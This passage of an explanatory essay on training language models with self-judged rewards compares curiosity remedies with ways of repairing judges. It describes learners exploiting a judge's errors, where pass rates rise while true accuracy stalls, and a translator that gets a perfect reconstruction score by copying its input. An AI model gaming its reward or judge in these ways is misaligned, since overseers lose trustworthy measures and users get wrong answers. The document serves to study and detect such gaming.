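They also describe ways to create checks for tasks that lack them. One is to turn questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice tests. Another is to have the model reconstruct its original input from its own output. This needs no labels but can reward the wrong behavior, since a translator that copied the text unchanged would allow a perfect reconstruction. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends outside validation, wherever it is available, for models that train on their own criticism. Where it isn't available, the survey suggests using different models as critics, filtering out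 poor criticism, and comparing each revision with the original.

### Which curiosity remedies carry over

The remedies for the noisy-television problem seem to offer ways to repair self-judging without labels. A developer could reward improvement in the score, subtract the part of the score that reflects the judge's errors, or phase the reward out during training.

**Rewarding improvement.** If S_t is the judge's average score at step t, a reward for improvement pays S_{t+1} − S_t. Added up over a whole run, these payments come to

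S_T − S_0,

the last score minus the first. The first score is fixed before training begins, so a learner that maximizes its total improvement is simply maximizing its final score. Every way of fooling the judge remains as profitable as before.

For a curious agent, the sum also has this form: the first prediction error minus the last. The world model's error measures how far its predictions are from observations it didn't produce, so on a fixed set of observations the error falls only if the predictions get better. A judge's score, however, can rise even if the answers don't improve. In Zhou's audit of a self-judging model, a reward for improvement in the pass rate would have totaled 0.22 over training, while one for improvement in accuracy would have totaled −0.007.

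Rewarding the judge for improving has the same problem, because someone has to define improvement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it meant giving scores closer to the experts' scores. Without such scores, a developer could reward the judge for agreeing with itself more often, but the model trained on moral dilemmas became more consistent while getting worse at identifying the morals of fables. CPMobius, a system that He and colleagues mention, rewards a coach model for changes in a player model's performance, and a reward of this type can be no more reliable than the performance measure it uses.

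**Subtracting irreducible error.** A curious agent can estimate noise from errors that persist, but a judge's mistakes leave no such trace.

With labeled answers, a developer can measure the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, TPR and FPR. Rearranging the formula for the pass rate then gives the true accuracy as

(pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In Zhou's audit, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones before training. Correcting the starting pass rate of 0.72 for these error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 23%, close to the true 21%. But the same correction applied to the final pass rate of 0.94 gives 94%, when the true accuracy was 20%, because training had raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. A judge's error rate changes as the learner finds better ways to exploit it, unlike television static, which stays equally unpredictable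 however long the agent watches it. A developer would therefore need to label fresh answers throughout training to keep the correction accurate.

**Fading the reward out.** This remedy transfers best. Dai and colleagues got their highest accuracy by cutting off the bonus for surprising answers partway through training, and a developer could do the same with a bonus for confidence. The main reward has to come from an answer key, so that the model still has a reward to train on after the bonus is gone. If self-judging is the only reward, fading it out ends training, and the developer can use a small labeled sample to decide when to stop.

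It also helps to keep the self-computed reward separate from the outside one. Burda and colleagues estimated future curiosity reward and future game reward separately, partly because only the curiosity reward changes with training. A developer who logs a language model's self-computed reward separately from its answer-key reward can see when one rises without the other.

| Design choice | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves | Sign to watch for |
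|---|---|---|---|
| Random fixed target with a learning predictor | Endless reward for an unpredictable next step | Attraction to observations that are always new, such as static | The bonus stays high in a place the agent visits often |
| Frozen judge | Drift in the scoring standard | Exploitation of the judge's fixed errors | The judge's score rises while accuracy on a labeled sample stalls or falls |
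| Majority votes fixed before training | Votes that reinforce themselves | Learning the votes that were wrong | Agreement with the votes rises while accuracy on new problems falls |
| Majority votes updated during training | Dependence on the starting model's votes | Collapse into agreement | Different questions start to get the same answer |
| Judge repaired between uses and frozen during them | The return of known faults | Faults that no test case covers | High-scoring answers fail a fresh human review |
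| Judge trained on expert scores | Leniency that the experts' scores expose | Errors shared by writer and judge, especially once labeling is automatic | Agreement with new expert scores falls |
| Answer key or program | Persuasion | Right answers from faulty reasoning, and tasks with nothing to compare | Final answers are correct but the working contains errors |
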